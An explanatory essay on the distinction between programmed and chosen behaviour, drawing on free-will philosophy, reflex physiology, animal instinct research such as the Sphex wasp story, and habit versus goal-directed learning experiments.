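# Programmed and Chosen Behaviour, and Whether They Differ in Kind or in Degree

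## What is meant by programmed and by chosen

People commonly call some behaviour programmed, such as the jerk of a knee under a doctor's hammer, the nesting routine of a wasp or the click of a thermostat. They call other behaviour chosen, such as accepting a job or refusing a bribe. *Programmed behaviour* is fixed in advance by a mechanism that the agent did not set and does not revise in light of what is at stake. *Chosen behaviour* occurs because the agent selected it over an alternative in light of what it wants, believes or values. (An agent is the person, animal or machine that is behaving.) Philosophers have argued over the distinction as a question of free will, while psychologists and neuroscientists study it as voluntary action or automaticity. They do not agree on where the distinction falls or whether it is a single distinction.

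The distinction between programmed and chosen behaviour matters for responsibility, trust and respect. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, point out that courts mostly punish people for actions they intended and could have avoided, so a patient whose knee jerks into the doctor is not to blame. Frith (2013), in *The psychology of volition*, adds that the sense of being responsible for one's actions helps to hold groups together. Trust depends on the distinction because an official who turns down bribes because she understands the harm they do will probably also turn down one disguised as a holiday invitation, while an official who has merely learned to push envelopes back across the desk may not. Respect for a patient's choices depends on it too, since a surgeon must stop when a lucid patient says no but need not treat a flinch from the needle as a refusal.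 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) lists the old question of whether human dignity requires a special kind of control over one's actions, and anyone who suspects that some animals or machines make choices will want to ask something similar about them.

### A child runs into the road

A woman is driving along a country road when a child runs out ahead of her. Her shoulders jump and her eyes blink. This startle is a reflex, a fast response through a short nerve pathway, and she could hardly have suppressed it. Her right foot goes to the brake, as it has thousands of times before. She realises that the car will not stop in time, sees an oncoming lorry and a ditch on her side of the road, and steers into the ditch, knowing that she may get hurt. Meanwhile, the car's automatic emergency braking system, which uses sensors to detect obstacles, has applied the brakes independently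 of her.

A driver can make a considered decision about the ditch only if the child is some distance away. Scientific American's *130 Milliseconds* reports that drivers in a simulator took 130 milliseconds to hit the brakes after intending to, in which time a car at 60 miles an hour covers 12 feet. Weighing ditches and lorries would take additional time. The researchers timed the intention using electrodes that monitored brain activity, so they detected something before the braking that they were willing to call an intention.

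Most people would say that the driver chose the ditch, and that the startle and the automatic braking were programmed. They tend to hesitate over the foot. The hesitation is reasonable, because "programmed or chosen?" runs together at least five questions. Did something outside set the response off, or did the agent start it? Is the response rigid or flexible? Could an onlooker have predicted it? Was the agent conscious of it? And did someone or something else install it, or is it the agent's own? For the four responses the answers look roughly like this:

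| Response | What sets it off | Flexible? | Predictable? | Conscious? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startle | The sight of the child | Hardly | Largely | Only once under way | Inheritance |
| Foot on the brake | The sight of the child | Somewhat | Largely | Barely | The driver's own practice |
| Swerve into the ditch | The sight of the child, then weighing | Very | Less so | Yes | The driver's own judgement |
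| Automatic braking | A sensor reading | Within its design | Largely, by its engineers | No sign of it | The manufacturer |

If the five answers always moved together, it would not matter which of them people had in mind. They don't move together.

### How the contrasts come apart

The first question does not separate the swerve from the other three responses, since the child triggers all four. Bonicalzi and Haggard give another driving example. Mary, on her way home from work, waits at a red light and presses the accelerator when it turns green. An outside cue triggers the movement, yet she acts voluntarily, as part of getting home. In a second version the light is broken, and Mary has to judge for herself when to go. Bonicalzi and Haggard conclude that we should ask how much of the information needed for the action the agent has to supply, rather than whether there is an outside trigger.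 They call this autonomy, and it comes in degrees. By this measure the swerve is much more autonomous than the braking, because seeing the child does not by itself determine the choice between the ditch and the lorry.

The same difficulty arises in laboratory work. In one condition of a typical experiment, people press the left key when a red light goes on, and in the other they press whichever key they like. The second condition is the "freer" one, but Frith observes that both are voluntary, since the participants could have ignored the experimenter.

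A trigger may also work only because of an earlier decision. In *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, Hommel (2019) describes an experiment by Valle-Inclán and Redondo in which people pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a circle, which appeared on the left or right of the screen. When participants knew the rule beforehand, a circle on the left produced brain activity of the kind that prepares the left hand, even if its colour called for the right. When the circle came before the rule, this activity did not appear. The stimulus had its automatic effect only on people who had already taken on the task. Hommel uses an old term for this, the "prepared reflex", in which a person sets a goal and then reacts automatically because of it. Similarly, a driver does not decide to brake at the moment a child appears, but she did set out to drive somewhere without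 killing anyone, and her foot moves because of that continuing aim. Hommel also claims that almost every action is both willed and habitual. The experiment supports this claim for key presses and, plausibly, for braking, but gives no reason to think that the startle depends on a goal.

Predictability does not always match the other contrasts between programmed and chosen behaviour. Frith reports that a movement of air on one side triggers a cockroach to run away from that side, but that nobody can predict the exact angle it will take. A person who always takes the option she expects to be best acts from her own estimates of value, yet anyone who knows those estimates can predict what she will do.

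Consciousness has caused the most argument, because many psychologists long assumed that it always accompanied the other features. They took mental processes to be either unconscious, unintended, effortless and unstoppable, or conscious, intended, effortful and controllable. Bargh (1994), in *The four horsemen of automaticity*, separated awareness, intention, efficiency and control, and argued that complex social behaviour usually mixes them. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, goes further and defines each feature separately. On her account, a person controls a process if they have a goal to start or stop it, the intended result occurs, and it occurs because of the goal. A person can therefore lack control over starting a process but still be able to stop it, and neither kind of control is defined in terms of consciousness. For example, the driver may form no new goal of pressing the pedal,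 but she might manage to hold back if she noticed black ice. She can neither start a startle at will nor hold it back. Someone with a compulsive thought is painfully conscious of it but cannot get rid of it.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, say that nobody has ever shown the four features to correlate, and that there is good reason to think they are completely uncorrelated. Pennycook and colleagues, whom they were answering, did not concede this. They argued that a theory of two types of process needs only one defining feature, and so does not depend on the features correlating. Melnikoff and Bargh replied by quoting passages in which the same opponents list the features together. This dispute need not be settled here, because neither side defends the inference from "she did it without thinking" to "she could not have stopped", which people rely on when they call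 a quick response programmed.

The remaining two features, rigidity and origin, can also vary independently. Suppose the driver learned on an old car that skids if she brakes hard, and taught herself to pump the pedal. She now drives a car with antilock brakes, which work best under steady pressure, and when the child runs out she pumps. She built the habit herself, for a good reason, and in that sense it is as much her own as anything she does. It is also rigid, because she pumps even when pumping does harm, and she would disown the habit if she had a second to think. The definition of programmed behaviour at the start of this section requires that the agent did not set the mechanism and does not revise it, and her pumping meets only the second condition. Flexible behaviour can also have an outside origin. Parents may have worked hard to make their daughter honest, and she may still use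 judgment in applying her honesty, telling the truth to a friend but not to the friend's violent husband.

### Determined, and programmed

*Determinism*, which gets mixed up with these ideas, is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Whether it is true remains unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, which also distinguishes it from fatalism and predictability. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen whatever anyone does, for example because the gods will it. Predictability concerns what an observer could work out, and a deterministic world may be far too complicated for anyone inside it to predict. *Compatibilism* is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism denies this.

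Anyone who infers from determinism that everyone is programmed needs an argument for that step. Determinism, if true, applies equally to the startle, the swerve, the automatic braking and the child's running into the road, so it cannot be what people have in mind when they contrast one of these with another. If there had been a cyclist in the ditch, the driver would have done something else, because she would have seen him and cared about him, but her startle would have been the same. That difference between the two responses remains even if the laws of nature fixed both long ago.

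Determinism does not imply a programmer either. As the encyclopedia's entry notes, deterministic laws could govern a world whose starting conditions nobody arranged. In the entry's example, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts. The immediate causes are that the game is on, that he is a bit thirsty, and that he has enjoyed doing this on other Saturdays. These causes look a lot like his reasons for going, and hardly like interference.

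If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 together with the laws of nature also guarantees that Ted gets his beer, and that does not seem to be one of his reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments that start from this point. On the first, a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise, and under determinism nobody ever could. On the second, she acts freely only if she is the ultimate source of what she does, but under determinism the sources lie in a past before her birth. Compatibilists have mostly replied by denying that freedom requires these things, though some hold that people can do otherwise even in a deterministic world. If either argument works, determined actions are not free. We would need a further argument to show that a determined decision is *programmed* in the sense in which a startle is, since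 the decision still varies with what is at stake.

Behaviour can also be undetermined without being chosen. An engineer could build a device that picks its response by a truly random physical process, but few people would say that the device had chosen that response.

### Four possible answers

There are four main positions on how programmed and chosen behaviour are related.

One view is that chosen behaviour has some feature that programmed behaviour lacks, and that no behaviour has this feature only in part. This is what a *difference in kind* means here. Someone who holds this view has to say what the feature is and whether the movement of the braking foot has it.

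The other positions draw no such line. Behaviour may fall on a single graded scale, with the startle near one end and the swerve near the other, and "chosen" may describe the upper part of the scale, as "tall" does for height. This view implies that any two pieces of behaviour can be ranked, which is not obvious. The automatic braking is more flexible than the startle, because its engineers can make it respond to speed and distance, but the startle belongs to the driver's own body, so it is unclear which is closer to being a choice. Anyone who thinks that question is badly put may prefer several graded scales, which give a piece of behaviour a profile but no overall rank. Bonicalzi and Haggard's account is of this type, with autonomy, flexibility and control as its main dimensions. Both views make the difference one *of degree*.

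The last position is that programmed and chosen behaviour do not really differ. On this view, the swerve is as programmed as the startle, but the chain of causes behind it is longer and harder to see, and people call it chosen because they cannot see that chain.

A compatibilist can accept any of the first three answers, so compatibilism is not a fifth. An incompatibilist who thinks determinism is false can also accept any of the three. An incompatibilist who thinks determinism is true will deny that anyone chooses freely. That denial is close to the fourth answer but, as noted above, does not entail it.

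In-between cases do not show that the distinction between programmed and chosen behaviour is an illusion. Nobody can say at which minute day turns into night, yet noon still differs from midnight. A vague boundary leaves some cases unsettled and plenty of others clear. In-between cases do count against a sharp line, but only if they are really in between. Frith's example is the blink, which people can do when they like but cannot help doing when a puff of air hits the eye. A defender of the sharp line can answer that these are two different events, one chosen and one not, which use the same eyelid. Walking works in the same way, since a person may walk to the door on purpose, pace about while thinking of something else, or sleepwalk.

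Bonicalzi and Haggard take a harder case for that defender from Aristotle. Sailors in a storm throw their cargo overboard to save their lives. They do it willingly, but the storm leaves them no real alternative. Aristotle counted such actions as mixed. The defender can't assign the willing part to one action and the forced part to another, because there is only one event. The driver in the ditch is in much the same position, which is awkward because hers was supposed to be the clear case of a choice.

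## Reflexes and instinctive routines

The knee jerk is the usual example of a programmed response. A doctor taps the tendon just below the kneecap, which slightly stretches the large muscle at the front of the thigh. Sensors in the muscle, called muscle spindles, react to the stretch by sending impulses along sensory nerves to the spinal cord. Many of these nerve fibres connect there directly with the motor neurons that make the same muscle contract. The motor neurons fire, the muscle shortens and the foot kicks. The shortest route crosses only one junction between nerve cells, and the kick does not depend on any signal reaching the brain. In everyday life, this *stretch reflex* helps people to stay upright. When a knee starts to buckle, it stretches the same muscle, which then pulls the leg straight.

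A stretched muscle usually responds in several phases. If a machine suddenly pulls someone's forearm down and stretches the biceps, electrodes over the muscle pick up a short-latency burst of activity, produced by the spinal route, roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds after the pull. A long-latency burst follows at about 50 to 100 milliseconds, late enough for signals to have travelled to the brain's motor cortex and back. Voluntary activity begins at about 100 milliseconds at the earliest, and often later.

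A cutoff of 100 milliseconds does not cleanly separate programmed from chosen behaviour. In 1956, P. H. Hammond reported an experiment in which he told people beforehand either to resist a pull on the arm or to let go. The muscle's long-latency burst was strong if they meant to resist and weak or missing if they meant to let go, though it came too early to result from a new decision. They had decided before the pull, and that decision changed how the muscle reacted. This is another example of Hommel's "prepared reflex", but much faster than a key press.

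### How a simple reflex varies

Early in the twentieth century, many physiologists hoped to explain all behaviour as combinations of simple reflexes. As Chirimuuta recounts in *Reflex theory, cautionary tale* (2021), they treated reflexes as parts that stay the same whatever happens around them. The German neurologist Kurt Goldstein objected that even the knee jerk changes with the patient's posture and attention. Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who studied learned reflexes in dogs, worked in a specially built laboratory because footsteps, street cries or a passing shadow could spoil his results. Critics suspected that reflexes were constant only under such controlled conditions.

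Later measurements mostly favour Goldstein. Physiologists can bypass the muscle spindles and stimulate the sensory nerve with a small electric shock. The muscle's response is called the H-reflex, and its size indicates how strongly the spinal cord passes the signal on. The response is largest when a person is still, smaller during walking and smallest during running. A plausible reason is that the ankle has to bend at every step, and a full-strength reflex in the calf would resist the movement. The knee jerk varies too, and gets bigger if the patient hooks the fingers of both hands together and pulls. Doctors have used this technique since Ernő Jendrassik described it in 1885.

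Some reflexes reverse depending on what the animal is doing. If something bends a resting stick insect's leg, the leg muscles resist. When the insect is active, the same signal from the same sense organ makes the muscles assist the movement. Researchers found a similar reversal in cats whose spinal cords they had cut off from the brain. A stimulus to the skin excited one set of leg muscles in one phase of the step and the opposing set in the next. No signals from the brain could reach the cats' legs, so a response can suit the circumstances without the animal having considered them.

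Reward can change a reflex too. The neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues trained monkeys by rewarding some when the stretch reflex in the arm was larger than usual and others when it was smaller. Over weeks, the reflex grew in the first group and shrank in the second. Wolpaw concluded that a reflex is voluntary to the extent that an animal can be trained to change it in this way.

That conclusion seems too strong. The monkey's reflex did change because of something the monkey wanted, which is more than one expects of a programmed response. But each response was over before the monkey could have done anything else, and nothing suggests that it chose a large reflex over a small one. The mechanism could be revised over weeks, but not within the milliseconds a response took. Anyone who calls a response programmed because the agent "cannot revise it" therefore has to specify the period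 in which revision is impossible.

### Five physiologists and two words

In 1998 Wolpaw organised a workshop in Key West, Florida, on whether "reflex" and "voluntary" were useful scientific terms or outdated ones that researchers should drop. At least a thousand abstracts a year used one or the other. Five physiologists each gave a different analysis. Arthur Prochazka, Gerald Loeb and John Rothwell linked voluntary behaviour to consciousness or to a person's ability to suppress a movement. François Clarac and Wolpaw linked it to the complexity of the path from stimulus to response.

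Prochazka had hoped to settle the matter by scoring movements. He listed the features that researchers associate with voluntary movement, which they describe as conscious, suppressible, self-generated, unpredictable, complex and learnt. A reflex is supposed to be the opposite on each count. If researchers could agree how much each feature mattered, they could rate any movement on all of them and add up the results. His colleagues objected to deriving a precise number from vague judgements, and one called the scheme "a classic example of bad pseudo-science".

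Combining the ratings into a single score would require someone to decide how much suppressibility counts against, say, complexity, and no measurement of the movement can settle that. The separate ratings are still informative, because they show that no movement was rated purely reflex or purely voluntary. The blink and the tendon jerk received some voluntary marks, since people can feel them and influence them a little. Hand movements that people made when they chose received some reflex marks, since people often make them without attention.

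Loeb wanted to reserve the word "reflex" for a triggered response that people cannot voluntarily modify while it is under way, though they may have prepared for it or changed it by training beforehand. He put walking and similar activities in a middle class he called preprogrammed, which run without conscious attention but slowly enough for the person to break off. By Loeb's standard, the startle of the driver in the first section is a reflex, and her braking is preprogrammed if she could have lifted her foot on noticing black ice.

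Rothwell argued that people almost never control a movement consciously from start to finish. They decide when to begin and judge afterwards whether it worked, and the rest runs automatically. He concluded that people ordinarily call a movement voluntary if they can interrupt it. His best evidence was alien limb syndrome, a rare condition that can follow a stroke. The patient's arm reaches out and grasps nearby objects without warning, and some patients sit on the hand to keep it still. The movements look purposeful and the patient is well aware of them, so neither apparent purpose nor awareness is enough to make a movement voluntary.

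Classifying movements as voluntary by whether people can suppress them also raises a difficulty. When people raise an arm, muscles in the back tense first to keep them balanced. They do not notice this and cannot prevent it without giving up the arm movement. Prochazka took this to mean that even raising an arm is not completely voluntary. It seems more natural to say that people choose actions rather than the contribution of each muscle. For example, someone can choose to go out and post a letter without choosing the angle of her left foot at the kerb.

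Clarac and Wolpaw avoided these problems by defining reflexes without reference to consciousness. Clarac would reserve "reflex" for the fastest and simplest connections, and for responses that a doctor or experimenter provokes as a test. For Wolpaw, a reflex depends on recent stimuli, while voluntary behaviour depends on both recent and remote ones. For example, how a person greets an old acquaintance in the street, if at all, depends on seeing her, but also on years of dealings with her and on the person's mood that day.

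Wolpaw also expected the class of reflexes to grow and the class of voluntary acts to shrink as physiologists traced more pathways. The Russian physiologist Ivan Sechenov had already claimed in 1863 that all action is reflex. But Wolpaw's expectation does not follow from his account of the greeting, because tracing the pathway would not make the greeting depend any less on the remote past. If tracing it were enough to make the greeting a reflex, then calling an act voluntary would only mean that physiologists had not yet traced its pathway, and a greeting could stop being voluntary without any change in the person who gives it.

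The workshop ended without agreement. Its participants thought that most brain scientists' views were probably still closest to those of John Hughlings Jackson, a nineteenth-century English neurologist. He arranged movements on a continuum from most to least automatic, and took the most automatic to be the oldest in evolution. His evidence came from patients whose primitive reflexes returned when disease damaged the higher brain centres that normally suppress them. For instance, a baby grasps anything that touches its palm, and some adults with frontal lobe damage begin to do so again.

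Jackson's continuum accounts for such patients, but the alien hand does not fit it well. The hand's movements are elaborate and hard to predict, and the patient is conscious of them, which should put them near the voluntary end, yet the patient can stop them only by sitting on the hand.

### Floating arms and tics

Readers can produce a milder version of that conflict, called the Kohnstamm phenomenon, by standing in a doorway and pressing the backs of both hands outwards against the frame for about a minute. When they step forward and relax, most people's arms drift upwards by themselves. The movement is as slow and as strong as an ordinary raising of the arms, but people report that their arms feel light, as if floating or being lifted by something hidden.

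De Havas, Ghosh and colleagues (2015), in *Sensorimotor organization of a sustained involuntary movement*, tested what happens when an obstacle blocks the Kohnstamm movement. In their first experiment, 16 people pushed outwards with one arm for 30 seconds and then relaxed, and the arm rose by itself. On some trials a steel rod stopped it after about 20 degrees, and the muscle's activity levelled off instead of continuing to increase. In a second experiment both arms rose and the rod blocked only one of them. When the experimenters removed the rod, the blocked arm started rising again and caught up with the other. People also overestimated how hard the arm was pressing on the rod. De Havas and colleagues suggest that in ordinary movement the brain keeps a copy of its own command and uses it to discount the resulting sensations, and that the Kohnstamm movement comes without such a copy.

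The participants chose to push and then to relax, and their arms rose as a side effect. An arm that met an obstacle stopped and then continued to the same position, which looked deliberate although nobody wanted the arm there. Persistence towards an end point is therefore poor evidence of choice unless something else shows that the agent wants to reach it.

Tics are sudden, repeated movements or sounds, such as a blink, a shrug or a grunt. They often follow an urge, like an itch or tension, that builds until the person gives way. Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri (2022), in *We Move or Are We Moved?*, classify tics as "semivoluntary". Many patients can hold a tic back on request, fully or partly, and many are unsure whether they made the movement or it just happened. Rothwell pointed out that patients eventually give in to the urge, usually with a burst of tics afterwards.

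If being able to suppress a movement were enough to make it voluntary, a tic would be voluntary for as long as the patient could have held it back. That seems half right. Holding it back is certainly something the patient does, often with effort and for a reason, such as sitting through a funeral. Giving way after ten minutes is harder to classify because, like scratching a mosquito bite, it is something people both do and cannot help doing. It is a single mixed event, like the sailors' throwing their cargo overboard.

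### Inherited sequences

A reflex is usually brief, but simple neural circuits can also run long sequences. In 1911 Thomas Graham Brown showed that a cat's spinal cord still produces the alternating muscle contractions of walking after it has been cut off from the brain and from sensation in the legs. Physiologists now call such circuits central pattern generators. Unlike reflexes, they don't need an outside stimulus for each step, but their output would not usually be called voluntary.

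In 1939 Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour in natural conditions, proposed that much instinctive behaviour in birds consists of *fixed action patterns*. In each one, a particular feature of the surroundings, called a sign stimulus or releaser, sets off a sequence of movements that runs to its end in much the same form every time. Young birds hatched in incubators also performed these sequences, so they could not have copied them from their parents.

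The best-known case is the greylag goose. When an egg rolls out of her nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back in. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, she keeps drawing her bill towards the nest. While the egg is there, she also moves her bill from side to side to stop it rolling off, but she stops doing this when the egg is gone. So the goose adjusts the side-to-side movement to the egg, but once she has started the pull towards the nest, she continues it even without the egg.

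More complicated routines show the same mixture. Some poison frogs carry their tadpoles on their backs to water. *Induced parental care in a poison frog* reports that tadpoles on a frog's back are enough to trigger the whole sequence, in which the frog heads quickly for a pool, inspects it, deposits the tadpoles and goes home. The frog relies on long-term memory to find the pool and the way back, so although the tadpoles trigger the trip, the route depends on what that frog has learned about its patch of forest.

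### The wasp and the cricket

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have mostly drawn their idea of an instinctive routine from digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*, which paralyse crickets and store them in burrows as food for their young. According to the standard story, a wasp brings a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. On one occasion this happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

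Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the routine to a computer's subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, quoted him in a 1982 magazine column and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical and unaware of itself. Hofstadter thought it "totally opposite to what we feel we are all about". The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the word in *Elbow Room* (1984) to name a fear about free will. The wasp looks thoughtful until someone finds the right test, and the fear is that people, though more complicated, may also be sphexish in ways that a cleverer experimenter could reveal.

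An imaginary wasp would be enough to show, as Dennett worries, that behaviour can look thoughtful without being so. But much of the story's force depends on its being true, and in *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) searched the literature to find out whether it was. The forty repeats come from the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species some distance away. Those wasps fell for the trick two or three times, then took the cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in. The next day, in another place, he again found wasps that he could fool every time. He decided that such wasps were the norm and the others exceptions, without saying why.

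Fabre believed that God had made each species with its instincts complete, so he may have preferred the stubborn wasps. In *The Ignorance of Instinct*, he writes that nothing is easy for instinct once an act departs from the usual course. But a page later he describes a *Sphex* that does not seem helpless outside her routine. She meets a praying mantis on her way home, drops her prey and charges the mantis. When she fails to shift it, she picks up her prey again and walks past beneath the mantis with her head turned towards it.

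George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists and Darwinians, expected variation and found it when they tried the test on an American *Sphex* that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day she went back into the burrow four times after they had moved her prey, and the next time she dragged it in without stopping. The following day she again went back four times before dragging it in, and on the last day seven times. The book from which Wooldridge probably took the story gives the Peckhams' result immediately after Fabre's. Wooldridge left out both the result and Fabre's name, so his readers had little chance of checking the story.

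Other observers got results in between. Gerard Baerends studied a related wasp that hunts caterpillars, and could make a wasp repeat the inspection up to twenty times before she broke off. Walter Teschner got the same maximum with that species, but only three or four repeats with another. He also noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they come out head first and ready to grab the prey. The apparently pointless inspection is useful to these wasps, and to skip it they would have to learn to turn somewhere else.

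Jane Brockmann published the largest test in 1985. Each time a wasp was in her burrow, Brockmann moved the prey to a different one of fifteen positions, in random order, up to eight centimetres from the entrance. Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 broke the loop by pulling the prey straight in, 5 gave up looking for it, and 4 did not finish for other reasons. When she retested 14 wasps, 4 stayed in the loop and 5 broke out. She believed the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards easily gets stuck.

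Keijzer concludes that the story is misleadingly one-sided, and as a claim about all *Sphex* wasps it is false. It has some basis, though, because more of Brockmann's wasps repeated the routine through all fifteen interruptions than broke it off. She stopped at fifteen, so nobody knows how many would have reached the forty repetitions in the story. The
 usefulness of the repetition does not show that it is flexible, since the stretch reflex is useful too. Natural selection may, for good reason, have favoured wasps that go back into the burrow after every interruption, without any wasp being able to act on that reason or set it aside when it does not apply.

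Keijzer suggests that the story lasted partly because it suited writers with different aims. Fabre could use the wasp to show how far insects are from minds like ours, and Wooldridge could use her to show that apparent intelligence, including ours, is only mechanism. Keijzer also cites an experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which moving shapes that normally look alive stopped looking alive to people who controlled the display. If the story works in the same way, people stop seeing the wasp as an agent partly because the experimenter can make her do what he likes. That would explain how the audience sees the wasp, but it would not show that she lacks agency, since a chess player is still an agent when a grandmaster forces move after move.

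### Nine nests

Research on digger wasps' memory suggests that the single loop is a small part of their lives. In 2025, Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster published a study of wild *Ammophila* wasps on a heath in Surrey. A mother digs a burrow, puts in a caterpillar and lays an egg on it. She returns two to seven days later to check on the larva and brings more food if it is alive. In the meantime, she starts other nests. The University of Exeter reports that a mother can remember up to nine nests at once, in bare sand full of other females' burrows, and that only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest.

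The mothers usually feed their young in order of age, choosing the nest with the eldest in 81% of cases, according to the science magazine Cosmos. If a larva has died, the mother lays a new egg and moves that nest to the end of the feeding order. The researchers swapped caterpillars while mothers were preparing their burrows. Mothers given a larger one waited longer before bringing more food and used the time to start another nest. According to Mongabay, an environmental news site, they apparently judge the remaining food on a later visit, so they would not have needed to remember the size of the first meal. Mothers made more mistakes when they had more young or when a death had changed the order.

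Some of this behaviour could still be programmed in this report's sense. "Feed the eldest first, and send a replaced egg to the back" is a rule, and the wasps may all have inherited it. But following it takes memory of particular places and times, and what the wasp does depends on what has happened to each larva. A wasp that keeps track of nine nests might well also go back into one of them fifteen times because a scientist keeps moving her caterpillar. An animal can be rigid in one task and flexible in another, so it is risky to infer from one repeated routine that the whole animal is a machine.

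Bumblebees can also behave in ways that are not part of their species' usual routines. *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (Prisco, 2026) describes bees that first got to know an artificial flower and a foam ball, and then learned to push the ball off the flower to reach sugar. When the researchers put the flower on the ceiling, most of these bees rolled the ball underneath it and climbed up. Bees do not normally build platforms, and nobody had trained these bees to do so. They may not have understood what they were building, since they had already learned that pushing the ball led to sugar. Even so, a bumblebee could not have inherited a fixed sequence for handling balls.

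One idea that survives from the *Sphex* story is that failing to notice a loop is a mark of rigidity. Airline pilots learn to restart certain checklists from the top if someone interrupts them, much as the wasp restarts its routine. A pilot whose colleague interrupted her forty times might restart many times, but she would ask what was going on long before the fortieth. She keeps track of her attempts, and when they keep failing in the same way, she has a reason to do something else. Twelve of Brockmann's wasps showed no sign of this in fifteen rounds.

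An animal may break out of a loop without having noticed it. Its urge to inspect might wear off, as a startle does when the same door bangs repeatedly. The Peckhams' wasp kept inspecting for four moves, then four, then seven on different days, so she seems to have carried nothing over from one day to the next. Teschner saw more impressive behaviour in a wasp nesting on a steep slope. Her caterpillar kept sliding away while she turned round, and after six failures she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs as she turned. A fading urge would not explain why the new movement suited the slope, though luck is hard to rule out with only one wasp.

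Noticing in this sense comes in degrees. An animal may break out of the routine after three rounds or after twenty. It may merely drop a step, or it may find one that deals with the obstacle, and it may or may not remember the next day. People are not always at the top of this range. Someone looking for her keys will often open the same drawer three or four times before she realizes they are not there.

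## Habits and actions aimed at a goal

Someone who opens the same drawer four times looking for her keys may still think they could be in it, or she may reach for it because she always puts them there. The first is a *goal-directed action*, which an agent performs because it expects a result it currently wants. The second is a *habit*, a learned response that a situation triggers directly, whether or not the agent still wants the result. Unlike a wasp's nesting routine, a habit comes from the agent's own past, and it often begins as a deliberate action. The two can look the same to an onlooker, so psychologists needed an experiment to tell them apart.

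### Making the food unwanted

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the standard experiment, *outcome devaluation*, in the early 1980s. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues describe its three steps in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Next, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unwanted by letting the rat eat its fill or by using a drug to make it sick after it eats them. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

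The last step must be done without food. If pressing the lever still produced pellets, which now disgust the rat, the rat could learn on the spot that pressing had a bad result, and even a habit would weaken. Without pellets, the rat will press less than a rat whose food is still good only if it combines two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are no longer good. If it presses just as much, experimenters conclude that the lever and its surroundings trigger the response directly, assuming that the rat has stopped wanting the pellets.

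After moderate training, the rats in these experiments pressed the lever less for the spoiled food, but after long training they kept pressing. The lever and the movement were the same, and only the amount of practice differed.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mice whose heads were held still by a steel ring, which will let researchers watch single brain cells while a habit forms. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, which lasted two days for some mice and seven for others, the drink became available at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds. Each mouse then had two ten-minute tests with a lever that did nothing. Before one test it could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for. Before the other it had the other flavour, so fullness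 alone could not explain a difference between the tests. Among 27 mice, those with two days of the last stage pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had earned, while those with seven days pressed about equally in both tests.

In a further test, the drink came every 20 seconds without a press, but each press restarted the wait. The mice with more training pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks, and they were still pressing more the next day.

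Manusky and colleagues also temporarily silenced part of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier work had linked to habits. Mice with seven days' training then pressed less for a drink they had just drunk their fill of, as if they had trained for only two. So the mice still knew about the lever after the longer training, but without the silencing, that knowledge did not control their pressing. The result also makes it unlikely that the heavily trained mice had kept pressing because they still wanted the drink.

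Reward schedules matter as well as repetition. *Bad habits–good goals?* (Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on habit and alcoholism, reports that animals form habits more readily when rewards become available after a variable time than when they depend on the number of lever presses. One possible reason is that pressing faster brings hardly any extra reward when rewards depend on time, so the animal has less experience of its pressing making a difference, but the review lists other explanations and does not settle on one. It also notes that some recent animal experiments failed to find that longer training produces habits.

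### A stored value and a computed one

Researchers who build mathematical models of learning explain these results by supposing that an animal can evaluate an action in two ways. It can keep a running score for the action and update the score after each attempt. In a task with a single step, the rule is:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value of pressing, r is the reward that has just arrived, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each press moves the score a fraction α of the way towards the latest reward. The other way is to work out the value afresh from what the animal knows about the action's results:

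value of pressing = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given pressing) × current value of the outcome

Suppose that every press brings one pellet, a pellet is worth 1, α is 0.1 and Q starts at 0. Q is 0.1 after one press, about 0.65 after ten and 0.99997 after a hundred. The computed value is 1 × 1 = 1, so the two methods agree. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless while the lever is out of reach. The computed value falls at once to 1 × 0 = 0, but the stored value stays near 1 because the rule changes it only after a press. During the test, the stored value falls to about 0.35 after ten presses without reward, but it falls just as fast in a rat whose food is still good. Experimenters therefore compare the two kinds of rat instead of waiting for the pressing to stop.

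An animal might also use both values at once. If it gives the computed value a weight of 0.6 and the stored value a weight of 0.4, then pressing is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 at the start of the test. This animal presses less than before but does not stop. Other weights would give pressing a value anywhere between 0 and 1, so on this model an action can be more or less habitual.

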